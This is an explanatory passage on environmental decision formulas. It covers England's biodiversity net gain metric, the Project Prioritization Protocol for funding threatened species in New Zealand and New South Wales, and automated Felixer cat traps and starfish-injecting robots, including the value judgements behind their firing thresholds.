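Ecologists probably make fewer mistakes in the field than they did in the photo test. Of the "don't know" answers, 89% were because the images weren't clear enough or the ecologist needed to visit the site. Only 8% of the ecologists recognised that the good neutral grassland met one of the necessary criteria, possibly because of the photographs. But in interviews, ecologists also described problems with fieldwork, such as tight budgets, surveys outside the best season, and vague criteria like whether a parcel is "a good example of its habitat type".

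### Software for the metric

The official calculator is a set of Excel spreadsheets. The environment department, Defra, plans to replace them with an online service that includes interactive maps. Its *Government response and summary of responses* (2026) also proposes to explore using image analysis to record existing habitats on small sites where the rules don't require an ecologist. Defra accepts that judging a habitat's condition automatically is difficult, and is considering default values that a developer could override with an ecologist's advice.

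Salamanca Leon and colleagues suggest that AI could assess drone or satellite images if researchers train it on good field data and ecologists check its results. Such a system could remove much of the variation between assessors, but it could also repeat the same mistake at every site. If it always rated flower-rich turf too low, every developer who built on such turf would owe too little compensation, and a second assessment by the same system would not reveal the error.

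### Scrub and rewilding

In 2021, critics objected that an earlier version of the metric penalized rewilding, in which landowners let natural processes reshape the land. Rewilded fields usually fill with bramble, thorn and young trees, and the metric counted this scrub as a sign of damage.

The government has revised the metric several times since then. In the current version, mixed scrub is a habitat of medium distinctiveness, the same as neutral grassland, so a thicket that an ecologist maps as its own parcel can score well. Scrub scattered through a grassland still counts against it. *Leveraging Biodiversity Net Gain to address invertebrate declines in England* (Duffus, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) explains that most grasslands must pass at least five criteria to count as good. One criterion limits scrub to 5% of the area, and another sets the same limit for a group of plants that includes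 creeping thistle, white clover and nettle.

Suppose a hectare of neutral grassland in good condition scores 12 units. Over several years, bramble spreads to 10% of it and thistles to 8%. The grassland now fails two of its six criteria and drops to moderate condition, which scores 8. An owner who clears the bramble and thistles can regain the 4 units. But creeping thistle, bramble and white clover are among the richest sources of nectar on pasture, and 730 species of pollinating insects are known to use them.

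The limit makes sense for someone who wants to keep a meadow, because scrub can eventually replace the flowers, but it sets the wrong goal for someone who wants a shifting mixture of grass, thorn and trees.

The mapping rules add to the problem because ecologists must divide a site into parcels that each have one habitat type and one condition, so they have to draw a line through a gradual change from grass to scrub. The metric has no category for these transitions, which support at least 2,653 invertebrate species in the UK.

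Restoration projects that need planning permission can also be subject to the 10% rule. One reader of Defra's blog described a project to create 5 hectares of saltmarsh, for which the landowner had to pay a considerable sum for a 30-year legal agreement. Defra plans to exempt developments whose main purpose is to help biodiversity, but had not set a date when readers asked after the August changes. It also plans to review a rule that can discourage projects to restore natural processes along rivers and coasts.

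### How to score well without helping wildlife

Developers aim to build at a profit and treat the 10% gain as a constraint, so they have a reason to meet it as cheaply as they can. This makes the metric vulnerable to Goodhart's law.

Developers can meet the requirement cheaply by replacing a large, poor habitat with a small, good one. For example, 6 hectares of modified grassland in poor condition score 6 × 2 × 1 = 12 units, and the developer must provide 10% more, or 13.2 units. New neutral grassland in good condition scores 12 units per hectare before the risk multipliers. If the multipliers halve that score, 2.2 hectares are enough, and the developer can build on the other 3.8. Duffus, Lewis and colleagues cite a study by Rampling and colleagues that linked this kind of exchange to a 38% loss of green space.

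The exchange can be good for plants if the smaller area becomes a flower-rich meadow, but the meadow's good condition is only a forecast when the council approves the plan. Small, isolated populations also die out more easily, and many of the new habitats are inside housing estates, where trampling, dog waste and weedkiller can damage them.

A developer can also try to lower the starting score. The crudest way is to clear the site first, but the law prevents this by counting the site's value before the clearance if it was cleared without permission since 30 January 2020. An ecologist who settles every doubt in the developer's favour is much harder to detect, because honest ecologists often disagree about condition.

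The government has rejected at least one change that would have made it easier to inflate scores. It had asked whether wildlife-friendly features in private gardens should count towards biodiversity gain. Most respondents opposed the idea, partly because councils would struggle to check whether new owners had kept features such as ponds, and Defra dropped it.

### Why use a simple proxy at all

The invertebrate study shows how much work it takes to measure species directly. In 2023, Duffus and colleagues collected 252 trap catches from the 22 parcels over three separate months and sent them to a commercial laboratory for DNA analysis. The species changed so much between months that a single visit would have been misleading. To score a parcel with the metric, they needed a map, a walk around the site and a survey of the plants in five to ten one-metre squares. A builder of three houses could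 pay for the metric survey but probably not for the trapping and DNA analysis.

Additions that make ecological sense can also be impractical. An earlier version of the metric had a multiplier for how well a site connected with other habitats, but Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, removed it because users found it too difficult.

A fixed formula is also easier to enforce. Marshall and colleagues note that governments have made such metrics more prescriptive over time, because advisory metrics produced poor results and local regulators often lacked the capacity to evaluate proposals. A council officer with little ecological training can reject a plan that scores 9% when 10% is required. If developers could choose their own measure, each would have a reason to choose the one that made its site look best.

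Defra's *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026) forecasts that the policy will prevent the loss of 6,000–10,000 hectares of habitat a year. This figure measures habitat, so it doesn't answer the doubts about animals. Still, the law should be judged against earlier legislation, and Salamanca Leon and colleagues think it is likely to do better, partly because developers now involve ecologists sooner.

The metric is therefore easiest to defend as a minimum standard that people supplement with other evidence. Duffus and colleagues recommend adding species surveys, which would help most on sites that score low but may hold rare animals. In 2025 they warned that the government was instead proposing to collect less species data to speed up planning.

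### Who still has to use it

In 2026 the government mostly changed who has to use the formula, not the formula itself. Since 6 August, applications for sites of 0.2 hectares or less have been exempt, as have temporary developments lasting up to five years. Neither exemption applies if the development harms a priority habitat, one of the types officially listed as most important for conservation. People building their own homes lost their separate exemption, though most small plots qualify under the new one. Small developments that still need a gain can now go straight to buying units elsewhere.

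Defra expects the 0.2-hectare rule to exempt about half of the residential permissions that previously needed a gain, but to reduce the units of existing habitat that developers must compensate for by only about 12%. Bristol Tree Forum's *Small sites, big losses* (2026), based on 505 developers' plans from 59 planning authorities, also found that the rule exempts roughly half of all sites. Defra argues that councils can concentrate on larger sites, where there is more to gain. The 12% is measured with the metric, though, so it would understate the loss of any small site that is rich in insects but scores low. The rule also gives a developer with 0.21 hectares a reason to leave a strip of land out of the application.

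An older exemption covers developments that affect less than 25 square metres of habitat and less than 5 metres of hedgerow. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), which campaigns against the exemptions, says developers widely abuse this one because they can declare that they qualify. The RSPB's *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026) reports that about 86% of applications claimed an exemption in the policy's first year, more than half of them this one. Many applications, such as those to change how a building is used, affect no habitat, so the figures don't prove abuse. Still, the 10% rule reached only a small share of applications even before August.

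In the Budget of 28 October, the government announced a further exemption, for housing on previously developed land of up to 1.5 hectares. Such land can be rich in wildlife. The RSPB cites Canvey Wick, a former oil refinery site with 3,200 species, including the rare shrill carder bee. Previously developed land and very small sites are also more common in deprived areas, where people already have the least nature nearby. The RSPB says more than four in five applications in these areas could now be exempt from the requirement, in which case their residents will benefit least from the policy.

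Since 2 November, the rule has also covered large infrastructure projects such as railways and power stations, which must deliver a 10% gain when they apply for consent. Defra applies the requirement only to the habitats these projects affect, not to the whole site.

Councils' power to ask for more than 10% has been in dispute. National planning policy published in August directed them not to require more in their local plans. The rewilding charity Lifescape threatened legal action in September. On 12 November it announced that the government had clarified that councils keep this power.

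Defra plans to change the formula by basing the distance multiplier on 48 large areas instead of council and landscape boundaries, which would let developers replace habitat farther away without a penalty. It is also considering a new medium-distinctiveness category for the sparse vegetation on derelict land. In *Government confirms forthcoming changes to Biodiversity Net Gain rules*, CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists, judges that the reforms are mainly meant to reduce burdens on developers, not to improve results for nature.

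### Copies in other countries

Metrics based on England's have appeared in Scotland, Sweden, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, India, Singapore and the United States, and the consultancy Ramboll has launched a "global" version. The multiplication is easy to copy, but the distinctiveness scores and checklists reflect English views about which habitats are rare and what a healthy habitat looks like, so a 5% limit on scrub, for example, would make little sense on a savanna.

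Some of these metrics are intended for biodiversity credits, which companies buy voluntarily. CAPTAIN's simulated credits depended on each species' extinction risk, but a credit based on habitat area and condition can be sold without anyone checking which animals live there. Duffus and colleagues warn that buyers may lose confidence if the benefits turn out to be exaggerated. They point to the voluntary carbon market, where trading volume fell by 56% in the year after West and colleagues reported in 2023 that offset projects were delivering less than promised.

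## Ranking threatened species for funding in New Zealand and New South Wales

England's metric scores habitats, whatever species live in them. An agency that pays for the recovery of threatened species has to compare the species themselves, and it rarely has enough money for all of them. The governments of New Zealand and the Australian state of New South Wales have both used the Project Prioritization Protocol, a fixed formula like England's metric, to help decide this spending.

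### How the score works

Joseph, Maloney and Possingham (2009), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources among Threatened Species*, developed the protocol for New Zealand. Possingham had also helped to create Marxan. Most advice at the time was to rank species by how endangered or how valuable they were. Joseph and colleagues objected that such rankings leave out what it costs to help a species and how likely the help is to work. Their score for a project is:

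$$\text{score}=\frac{W\times B\times S}{C}$$

Here *W* is the weight of the species, *B* the benefit, *S* the chance that the project succeeds and *C* the project's cost. The benefit is how much the project raises the species' chance of being secure in 50 years. Experts estimate *B* and *S*.

Suppose a project for species A has a benefit of 0.5, a success chance of 0.8 and a cost of $1 million, while a project for species B has a benefit of 0.8, a success chance of 0.5 and a cost of $4 million. Benefit times success is 0.4 for both. If the species have equal weights, dividing by cost in millions gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0.1. The projects would tie if B had four times A's weight.

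Real costs differ far more than this. *Prioritising and evaluating biodiversity projects* (Cullen, 2011) compares New Zealand recovery programmes by the improvement in a species' status, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and summed over the years. One unit of improvement cost about $41,000 for tuatara, a lizard-like reptile, on Brothers Island and about $2.3 million for the takahē, a large flightless bird. The takahē would therefore need 57 times the tuatara's weight to rank equally.

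The program draws up a list by starting with every project and repeatedly removing the one with the lowest score until the rest fit the budget. It recalculates the scores after each removal because some projects share costs. If two species both benefit from a $100,000 rat-control operation, each project's cost might include $50,000 for it, and removing one project raises the other's share to the full $100,000. The score gives no weight to the rats.

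This procedure can miss the best combination when a few projects are large compared with the budget. Suppose an agency has $4 million and two possible projects, one that costs $1 million and has an expected gain of 0.4, and another that costs $4 million and has an expected gain of 0.8. The cheaper project has the higher score, so the agency would fund it and could not afford the other, which has twice the expected gain. The Conversation's *New data tool can help scientists use limited funds* describes an American tool that instead searches for the best set of projects that fits the budget, which is called a "knapsack problem". With hundreds of small projects, the difference between the two methods is usually minor.

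### The New Zealand test

Joseph and colleagues compared five ways of ranking 32 projects, on a budget that Cullen gives as $20 million. The protocol funded 16 projects when all species were weighted equally and 11 when each species was weighted by its value. Ranking by value alone or by threat alone was inefficient and helped fewer species.

The weights in this test measured evolutionary distinctness, or how few close relatives a species has. Cullen explains that each species' weight was 1 divided by the product of the number of species in its genus, genera in its family and families in its order. The only species in an order gets a weight of 1. A species gets 1/24 if there are two species in its genus, three genera in its family and four families in its order.

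The weights reduced the number of species protected from 16 to 11, but this doesn't show that equal weights are better, because counting every species the same already favours equal weights. Someone who cares about distinctness would want to know how much of it each list protected.

New Zealand's Department of Conservation consulted 105 experts in under 18 months and produced a ranked list for its senior managers. By 2012 it had 300 species on its priority list.

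### What New South Wales changed

Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues, in *A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment*, describe how the New South Wales government adapted the protocol for Saving our Species, a program launched in 2013. The program's objective is to maximize the number of threatened species secure in the wild in the state for 100 years. "Secure" means a 95% chance of having a viable population at the end of that time. The government applied the formula to 368 species, 312 of them plants, whose threats it could manage at particular sites. It dealt separately with species that are widespread, poorly known or found mostly in other states.

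The government dropped New Zealand's weights for distinctness and for living nowhere else, so every species formally counts the same. But the benefit term still favours species at high risk. The experts assumed that almost every project would raise the chance of a viable population to 95%, so the benefit depended on the chance without the project. They started with 90% for Vulnerable species, 30% for Endangered and 5% for Critically Endangered, and could adjust these values for each species. The starting values give benefits of 0.05, 0.65 and 0.90, so a Critically Endangered species scores 18 times as high as a Vulnerable one, all else being equal. Under CAPTAIN's reward, it scores only four times as high.

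The success term lowers the scores of projects with many actions. For each action, experts estimated the chance that managers could carry it out, that it would control the threat, and that the species would respond. The formula multiplies all these estimates. If each is 0.9, one action has a 73% chance of success and a project with five such actions has a 21% chance. Multiplying is correct if a single failure ruins the project, but too pessimistic if one action can make up for another's failure. A manager who adds a second colony as insurance raises the cost and lowers the estimated chance of success, so the score can fall even though the species is safer.

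Project costs ranged from about A$17,000 to A$23 million over 50 years. The top-ranked projects were cheap, and costs rose steeply further down the list. Only three of the 80 projects in the highest priority band were for animals, compared with about nine expected by chance.

| Species in order of priority | Cost per year | Average per species per year |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | A$0.48 million | A$4,800 |
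| Next 100 | A$1.34 million | A$13,400 |
| Next 100 | A$3.12 million | A$31,200 |
| Last 68 | A$4.88 million | A$71,800 |

Because many of the numbers were expert guesses, Brazill-Boast and colleagues recalculated the ranking 10,500 times with random errors added. A typical project could move across about 60 places, so they sorted the projects into five broad bands instead of relying on exact ranks. Staff also consider factors other than rank when they allocate funding, so a project that has built up local volunteers or years of data can keep its money after its rank falls.

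Under the previous program, 49 species had all their priority actions carried out between 2007 and 2011. For 2017 to 2021, the government planned complete projects for more than 300. According to the paper, much of this increase could be due to extra money, because the government had also committed A$100 million over five years.

### Choosing the weights

Bennett, Elliott and colleagues, in *Balancing phylogenetic diversity and species numbers in conservation prioritization*, tested the distinctness weight that New Zealand later used. The weight is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 plus the share of species in the genus that are threatened. If the whole genus is threatened, the first number also includes the share of threatened genera in the family, and so on. The second is 1 plus the number of levels, from species to family, at which the threatened members live only in New Zealand.

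Suppose species A belongs to a genus of three species, two of them threatened, and also lives abroad. Its weight is 1.67 × 1 = 1.67. Species B is the only member of its genus, lives only in New Zealand, and has one related genus, which is secure and also occurs abroad. Its weight is 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. A now scores 0.67 and B scores 0.75, so the agency would fund B's project, even though it costs four times as much as A's.

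The effect was milder than this example suggests on a list of 700 real species with a budget of NZ$30 million a year. Bennett and colleagues raised the weight to a series of powers, from 0 (distinctness ignored) to 5 (distinctness dominant). No setting funded more than 301 species. With a power of 1.25, the budget funded 296 and still reached 96% of the highest total distinctness in any run. This loss seems much smaller than in the 2009 test, where including distinctness meant funding five fewer projects out of 16. The later result is the better guide to a national budget because it covers 700 species instead of 32, though the two studies also used different weights.

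Putting more emphasis on distinctness was expensive. With a widely used alternative weight called EDGE (Evolutionarily Distinct and Globally Endangered) and a fixed goal of 300 species, one late increase in emphasis raised the annual cost by 21%, from NZ$36.9 million to NZ$44.8 million, for 1.3% more distinctness. About half the extra money went to a single Critically Endangered shrub. Ranking species by weight alone, without considering costs, required nearly four times the actual budget to fund 300 species.

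EDGE weights are also fixed in advance, which causes the duplication that complementarity is meant to avoid. The top five threatened amphibians on a worldwide EDGE list once all belonged to one genus. Saving one of them would save the genus and make the other four less urgent. New Zealand's weight changes as species leave the list, so a species gains weight when its relatives lose funding. Bennett and colleagues still advise against relying on distinctness alone, because it is an uncertain proxy for what a species does in nature or how well it can adapt.

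**Cultural importance.** In New Zealand, many species are taonga (treasures) to Māori. The Department of Conservation's *BioInvest* describes the department's current planning system, which has separate programmes for threatened, iconic and taonga species. The threatened species programme aims for long-term persistence, while the taonga programme aims to maintain or enhance populations. A population can be large enough to persist but too small for people to harvest, or confined to an island they never visit. Raising *W* would not fix this, because it only multiplies the value of survival. A separate programme also means that a taonga bird doesn't have to outscore a snail that costs less to save, though dividing the money between programmes still gives each one an implicit weight.

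Public appeal has long influenced spending without appearing in any formula, but New South Wales has now made that influence explicit. *Saving our Species* (NSW DCCEEW, 2024), the state environment department's current framework, has a separate group of "iconic" species, such as the brush-tailed rock-wallaby, which receive significant funding because the public expects it. The minister decides which species join the group.

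A species' public appeal may be more useful for raising money than for setting its weight. Bennett, Maloney and Possingham (2015), in *Biodiversity gains from efficient use of private sponsorship for flagship species conservation*, calculated that when donors sponsor a popular species, spending their money first on actions that also help other species could more than double the total gain. The gain was still always smaller than if planners could spend the same money on any threatened species. That comparison is hypothetical, though, because someone who gives money for a parrot might give nothing for a moss.

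A planner could instead weight species by their role in the ecosystem, as Perry proposed in 2010. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Which species will live* gives the example of whitebark pine in the Rocky Mountains, whose fatty nuts feed grizzly bears. The approach works only where ecologists understand the ecosystem well, which is rare, and many important species would probably go unrecognised. A higher weight for the pine could also count the same benefit twice, if the bears are on the list too and the planner has already included their gain in the benefit of the pine project.

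New South Wales has partly moved away from equal weights. NSW DCCEEW now considers evolutionary distinctness, ecological role, community value and the involvement of Aboriginal people, and reviews the weighting of these principles at the start of each funding cycle. This makes the choice easier to adapt but harder for outsiders to predict than under the 2013 formula.

### The dispute over triage

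Triage means sorting patients when there are too many to treat. In 2008 Madeleine Bottrill, Possingham and colleagues argued that conservation triage is just sound decision-making. Money spent on one species is not available for another, so every agency already chooses which species to fund. An agency that chooses openly can save more species and explain what it gave up. Brazill-Boast and colleagues likewise write that agencies set priorities whether or not they do so strategically.

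Critics answer that the method makes avoidable extinctions acceptable. In 2009 Michael Parr and colleagues urged conservationists to aim for zero extinctions instead. Some species have recovered from populations that looked hopeless. The black robin of New Zealand's Chatham Islands was down to five birds in 1980, with only one productive female, and now numbers in the hundreds. An expert estimating the project's chance of success in 1980 might well have given a figure low enough to end it.

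Defenders can reply that the formula doesn't penalise rarity, since species close to extinction usually have the most to gain. New South Wales has funded such species, including the Kaputar rock skink, which scientists recognised as a separate species in 2019. The state listed it as Critically Endangered in 2021, and it received a main project for 2022–26. But the formula could still undervalue species close to extinction if the estimates of success are too low. David Wiedenfeld and colleagues argued in 2021 that small populations are more resilient than supporters of triage assume. If they are right, better records of past recoveries would raise the estimates and give these species higher priority.

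Another objection is that triage treats the budget as fixed. A government can decide to spend more on wildlife, whereas doctors at an accident can't get more staff in time. Ralf Buckley warned in 2016 that triage wrongly suggests to politicians that losing some species is acceptable. Defenders say that a costed list shows politicians what more money would buy. Researchers who build such tools wrote in The Conversation that the ranking in New South Wales led to the additional A$100 million, but nobody knows what the government would have spent without it.

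The state's own figures partly support the critics. Complete projects for all 368 species would have cost A$9.8 million a year, less than half of the A$20 million a year that the government committed, although that money also had to cover hundreds of species outside the ranking. A state budget could still have covered the species at the bottom of the list, and calling them unaffordable would have been a political choice.

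The protocol also compares only recovery projects, so it leaves out options such as refusing permission to clear a forest, which might save a species at little cost to the conservation budget. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Threatened species and ecological communities* criticises the state's environment department for inconsistent efforts to work with the agencies that manage threats such as land clearing and invasive species.

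People believed the takahē was extinct until 1948, and after decades of costly work there are now about 500. A strict ranking by cost might have ended that work. In practice, governments protect popular species through separate programmes for iconic or taonga species, so the species most likely to miss out on funding are those that are both costly and little known, such as some shrubs.

### Australia's goal of no new extinctions

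In 2022 Australia's federal government adopted a ten-year plan with the goal of preventing any new extinctions. The protocol maximizes benefit within a budget, while the federal goal is a constraint. With $4 million for species A and B, the protocol selects A. Helping both costs $5 million, so no plan within that budget is acceptable under the federal goal, and the government has to find another $1 million. Even then, B's project has only a 50% chance of success.

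The New South Wales objective permits some losses even if everything goes to plan. A 5% risk for each of 368 species means about 18 of them would probably lack a viable population in the state after a century. Planners could lower the risk by managing more sites for each species, but they would secure fewer species for the same money.

The federal plan still has to choose among species. It names 110 priority species from roughly 2,000 listed threatened species and ecological communities, using criteria that include extinction risk, feasibility, uniqueness and importance to people. Defenders of triage can fairly call this a ranking, but the government must describe the result differently. If a frog outside the 110 dies out, the federal government has missed its goal, even though the protocol may still have maximized its objective.

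Michelle Ward and colleagues estimated in 2025 that preventing the extinction of 99 of the priority species would cost about A$15.6 billion a year for 30 years. That is more than 1,500 times the annual cost of the 368 projects in New South Wales. The gap is mainly because the state priced the fewest sites needed to secure species with small ranges, while Ward's team priced the control of threats such as weeds and foxes over vast areas. Ward's team also found that 16 of the species could not come off the threatened list, however much was spent.

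It can take decades to learn whether the goal has been missed. The IUCN declared the Christmas Island shrew extinct in October 2025, although the last confirmed sighting was in 1985. In November 2025 Australia's federal parliament passed reforms that narrowed an exemption for land clearing, a cause of extinction that recovery budgets don't address.

New Zealand has shifted towards urgency in ranking plans. The Department of Conservation focuses on preventing imminent and irreversible losses, and its ranking criteria include urgency, feasibility, uniqueness, contribution to the country's biodiversity and likely benefit. According to its *Managing our biodiversity*, the department can protect and restore 10–15% of species and ecosystems with current funding.

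The costed list has helped the department ask for more money. In December 2025, RNZ's *DOC warns rat numbers could double by 2090* (2025) reported that the department had told members of parliament it needed another NZ$150 million a year, on top of about NZ$360 million, just to prevent further decline. By June 2026 the Department of Conservation (2026) had raised the figure to NZ$207 million, the estimated cost of preventing extinctions among 900 species and ecosystems that need urgent help, but its budget was still about NZ$360 million.

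Neither government describes its ranking as AI. New Zealand's department uses what it calls a modelling tool to compare ways of setting priorities. NSW DCCEEW names several programs, including DiversiPhy, which searches for the set of species that preserves the most evolutionary history, and Site Centaur, an optimizer that compares combinations of sites. Experts review the results, and a panel recommends the final list.

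Machine learning is currently more useful for estimating which species are in danger. In 2022 Jan Borgelt and colleagues trained a model on species with a known Red List status and applied it to 7,699 species that the IUCN had too little data to classify. It predicted that 56% were threatened. In New South Wales, poorly known species can get money for surveys and research but can't enter the main ranking until someone works out how to help them. A prediction of high risk could give a species higher priority for a survey, but experts would still have to estimate the benefit, cost and chance of success of a project to save it.

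## Automated traps that kill one species to protect others

The Felixer is an Australian device for controlling feral cats and foxes. It stands beside a track or fence, runs on solar power and squirts sticky gel onto the flank of any animal that it classifies as a target. The gel contains 1080, a poison that many native Australian animals tolerate much better than cats do. Cats groom themselves compulsively, so they lick the gel off and die. The device decides within moments whether to poison an animal, and nobody checks the decision first, whereas experts can review a list of species for funding before anyone spends the money.

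Feral cats have contributed to most of Australia's mammal extinctions since European settlement. They are hard to poison with meat baits because they prefer live prey. Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024), in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, cite research in Queensland in which cats ate only 3.1% of the baits laid for them.

### How a Felixer recognises a cat

The older models use four laser rangefinders arranged in a diamond. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022) describe the firing rules in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* An animal must break two of the beams at the same time and at about the same distance, and it must move at about the speed of a cat or fox. It must not break the top beam, or block the bottom one for longer than a walking cat's legs would. An upright kangaroo is too tall to set off the trap. A spotted-tailed quoll,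 a native predator about as heavy as a cat, usually doesn't set it off because its body hangs low enough to block the bottom beam for too long.

These rules don't learn from data. Users can choose a "conservative" mode, which applies them strictly, or a looser "standard" mode. The makers designed the device for deserts, and it made more mistakes elsewhere. *The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith, 2025) reports that Felixers fired on koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs.

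The makers then added a camera and an image classifier, a machine-learning program that sorts pictures into categories. According to the Australian Wildlife Conservancy, a charity that helped develop it, the classifier learns from a database of images to tell feral cats from other local species. Rangers usually run a new unit without poison for several months until it stops mistaking other animals for cats. A national parks employee told Reardon-Smith that everyone wants the output but no one wants to train the algorithm.

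### When the device should fire

Suppose a device can estimate *p*, the probability that the animal in front of it is a target. Hitting a target is worth *B*, hitting a protected animal costs *H*, and holding fire counts as zero. The expected value of firing is:

$$pB-(1-p)H$$

This is greater than zero, so the device should fire, when:

$$p>\frac{H}{B+H}$$

If *H* equals *B*, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.9 if *H* is nine times *B*, and to 0.99 if *H* is ninety-nine times *B*. If an animal is 95% likely to be a cat, someone who thinks poisoning a quoll is nine times as bad as poisoning a cat is good would want the device to fire, but someone who puts the ratio at ninety-nine would not. They can agree about how accurate the camera is and still disagree about whether it should fire, because the ratio is a value judgement, like the weights between species in a funding formula.

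The older Felixers don't calculate a probability, but making their firing rules stricter has much the same effect as raising a threshold. The probability that a detected animal is a real target also depends on which other species live nearby. Rickards and colleagues ran Felixers without poison in Tasmania, where the sensors classified 48% of passing cats as targets, but also 23% of passing Tasmanian devils, an endangered marsupial. If cats and devils pass equally often, about 68% of the cats and devils that meet the firing rules are cats. If four devils pass for every cat, only 34% are. With a threshold of 0.5, the device should fire on these animals in the first case but not in the second, although its sensors work equally well in both.

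The harm also depends on the species. One cartridge contains 8 milligrams of 1080, and a dose of 4.2 milligrams per kilogram kills about half of devils. A devil of about 1.9 kilograms would receive that dose from one cartridge, while an adult of 8 kilograms would have to swallow more than four. A device with one threshold for every protected animal does not account for this difference.

### What happened in the field

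*Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) reports a six-week trial of 20 Felixers in a fenced desert paddock of 26 square kilometres. Pedler and colleagues ran up to nine at a time for 30 months in Sturt National Park, in the desert of New South Wales. *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23* (Wayne, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of up to eight in the forests of south-western Australia.

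| Place and setting | Cat passes classified as targets | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced paddock | 77% | None in 1,024 passes by animals, people and vehicles |
| Sturt, conservative | 20–23% | 4 of 979 kangaroo passes |
| Sturt, standard | 40–43% | 5 of 222 kangaroo passes |
| Sturt, image classifier | 44% | None in 601 nights of use |
| South-western forests, conservative | 31% | 1 of 4,296 detections |
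| South-western forests, standard | 42% | 28 of 3,733 detections |
| Tasmania, no poison | 48% | 23% of 528 devil passes |

Researchers had worried most about quolls because of their size and shape, but the sensors rarely misclassified them. In Tasmania the sensors misclassified one of 507 passes by spotted-tailed quolls and none of 154 by eastern quolls. Chambers (2023) lists 339 detections of western quolls in the south-western forests, none of them classified as targets. At Sturt the sensors misclassified nine kangaroos, one bilby (a small burrowing marsupial) and a tumbleweed. The kangaroos were all moving slowly on all fours.

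A Felixer in conservative mode hits fewer native animals than one in standard mode, but also fewer cats. Suppose 100 cats and 3,000 native animals pass a Felixer in the south-western forests. At the rates in the table, conservative mode would hit 31 cats and about one native animal, and standard mode would hit 42 cats and about 22 native animals. Switching to standard mode is worthwhile if the benefit of hitting one more cat outweighs the harm of wrongly spraying about two native animals. A manager could reasonably accept that exchange in those forests, because most of the mistakes there involved woylies, small marsupials whose adults can survive a single dose. Few managers would accept it if the mistakes involved young devils.

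At Sturt, the state parks service allowed only conservative mode for the first 24 months, which roughly halved the share of cats the device fired at. The image classifier later fired at the same share of cats as standard mode and at nothing else, but its trial was much shorter and could easily have missed a rare mistake.

Firing at cats doesn't always reduce their numbers. In the fenced paddock, the Felixers killed nearly two-thirds of about 50 cats. At Sturt, they fired at cats 292 times. Over a year, cameras there recorded 19 cats per 100 nights in an area where Felixers were used heavily, compared with 46 in a neighbouring area without control. But Pedler and colleagues compared only one area of each kind, and cats could move between them. Wayne and colleagues ran four trials, each over about 14,000 hectares, and the Felixers targeted between 4 and 17 cats in each. Cat detections fell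 significantly compared with an untreated site in only one trial, probably because new cats soon moved in.

John Read, who heads the company that develops the Felixer, co-wrote the Sturt, Tasmanian and fenced-paddock studies. The south-western study had no author from the company, though Read reviewed it, and its results for cat numbers are the least favourable to the device. Although Read co-wrote it, the Tasmanian study advises against using the device around devils without further safeguards.

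### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives a missed cat a value of zero, but the cat may come back. One young cat that got into a fenced refuge at Sturt walked past Felixers six times before one fired successfully. Such return visits favour waiting for a clearer view. A failed shot, however, can make a cat wary. During the main trial at Sturt, staff often failed to load enough cartridges, so the device made a loud bang and sprayed nothing. One collared cat that heard the bang lived near the Felixers for another nine months and never set one off again.

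The suffering of the cat doesn't appear in the formula at all. Among four collared cats with usable records, the time from firing until the animal lay still ranged from 1.5 to 7 hours. RSPCA Australia, an animal welfare charity, does not consider 1080 humane. Rickards and colleagues note that even an animal that survives a dose may have seizures and retch. Suppose every firing has an extra cost *S* for the suffering of whatever animal it hits. The threshold becomes:

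$$p>\frac{H+S}{B+H}$$

If *B* is 1, *H* is 9 and *S* is 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.95. If *S* is as large as *B*, the threshold is 1, and even certainty that the animal is a cat does not justify firing.

*B* is also uncertain because the aim is more native animals, and dead cats are only a proxy for that. Reardon-Smith notes that native species such as bilbies recover well where people remove every cat from a fenced area, but the benefits are much less clear where many cats remain. However, *Does aerial baiting for controlling feral cats in a heterogeneous landscape* (Palmer, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) found encouraging signs that northern quolls had spread in a baited part of Western Australia, even though cameras showed no significant fall in cats. If new cats moving in halve the value of killing one, a threshold of 0.9 should rise to about 0.95, so a trap in open country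 should have a higher threshold than one inside a fence.

Conservationists do not always want every cat gone. The managers at Sturt deliberately let a few into the area where Pedler and colleagues tested the Felixers, hoping that native animals would evolve to avoid cats. That plan requires some cats to survive, so whether killing one helps depends on how many are left.

Pets and dingoes raise the question of which animals count as targets. Pet cats and feral cats belong to the same species, and a camera image doesn't show who owns an animal. Owners can fit their pets with Bluetooth tags that switch off nearby Felixers, but this protects only pets whose owners know about the trap. Dingoes are legally protected in some places, but a since-revoked New South Wales order (NSW EPA, 2020) included small and medium-sized wild dogs among the Felixer's targets.

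A trap that catches animals alive can use a lower threshold, because people can release a quoll caught by mistake. Bush Heritage Australia, a conservation charity, is a partner in a project to build one, a soft net trap that recognises cats with a camera and then alerts people by phone. If catching a quoll does only a ninth as much harm as catching a cat does good, the threshold falls to 0.1. But somebody has to visit the trap quickly, which is difficult in the remote places where Felixers are most useful.

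### Robots that injected starfish

Crown-of-thorns starfish eat coral and can strip much of a reef during outbreaks. In 2015 Matthew Dunbabin and Feras Dayoub of Queensland University of Technology presented COTSbot, an underwater robot that found the starfish with an image classifier and injected them with bile salts. When the classification was uncertain, the robot was meant to take a photograph for a person to check later. Waiting for a person suits starfish better than cats, because a starfish will probably still be close by the next day, while a cat leaves the Felixer's range within seconds.

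The starfish is native to the Great Barrier Reef and does little damage at low numbers, so even if a robot identifies one with complete certainty, there may be no good reason to kill it. *B* depends on how many others are nearby and how much coral is left, which a classifier can't determine from a single animal.

A smaller successor, RangerBot, followed in 2018. The same team soon adapted it to spread coral larvae over damaged reefs and called this version LarvalBot. Neither robot replaced the divers who inject starfish by hand for the reef's control program.

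### Is it right to kill a cat to save a quoll?

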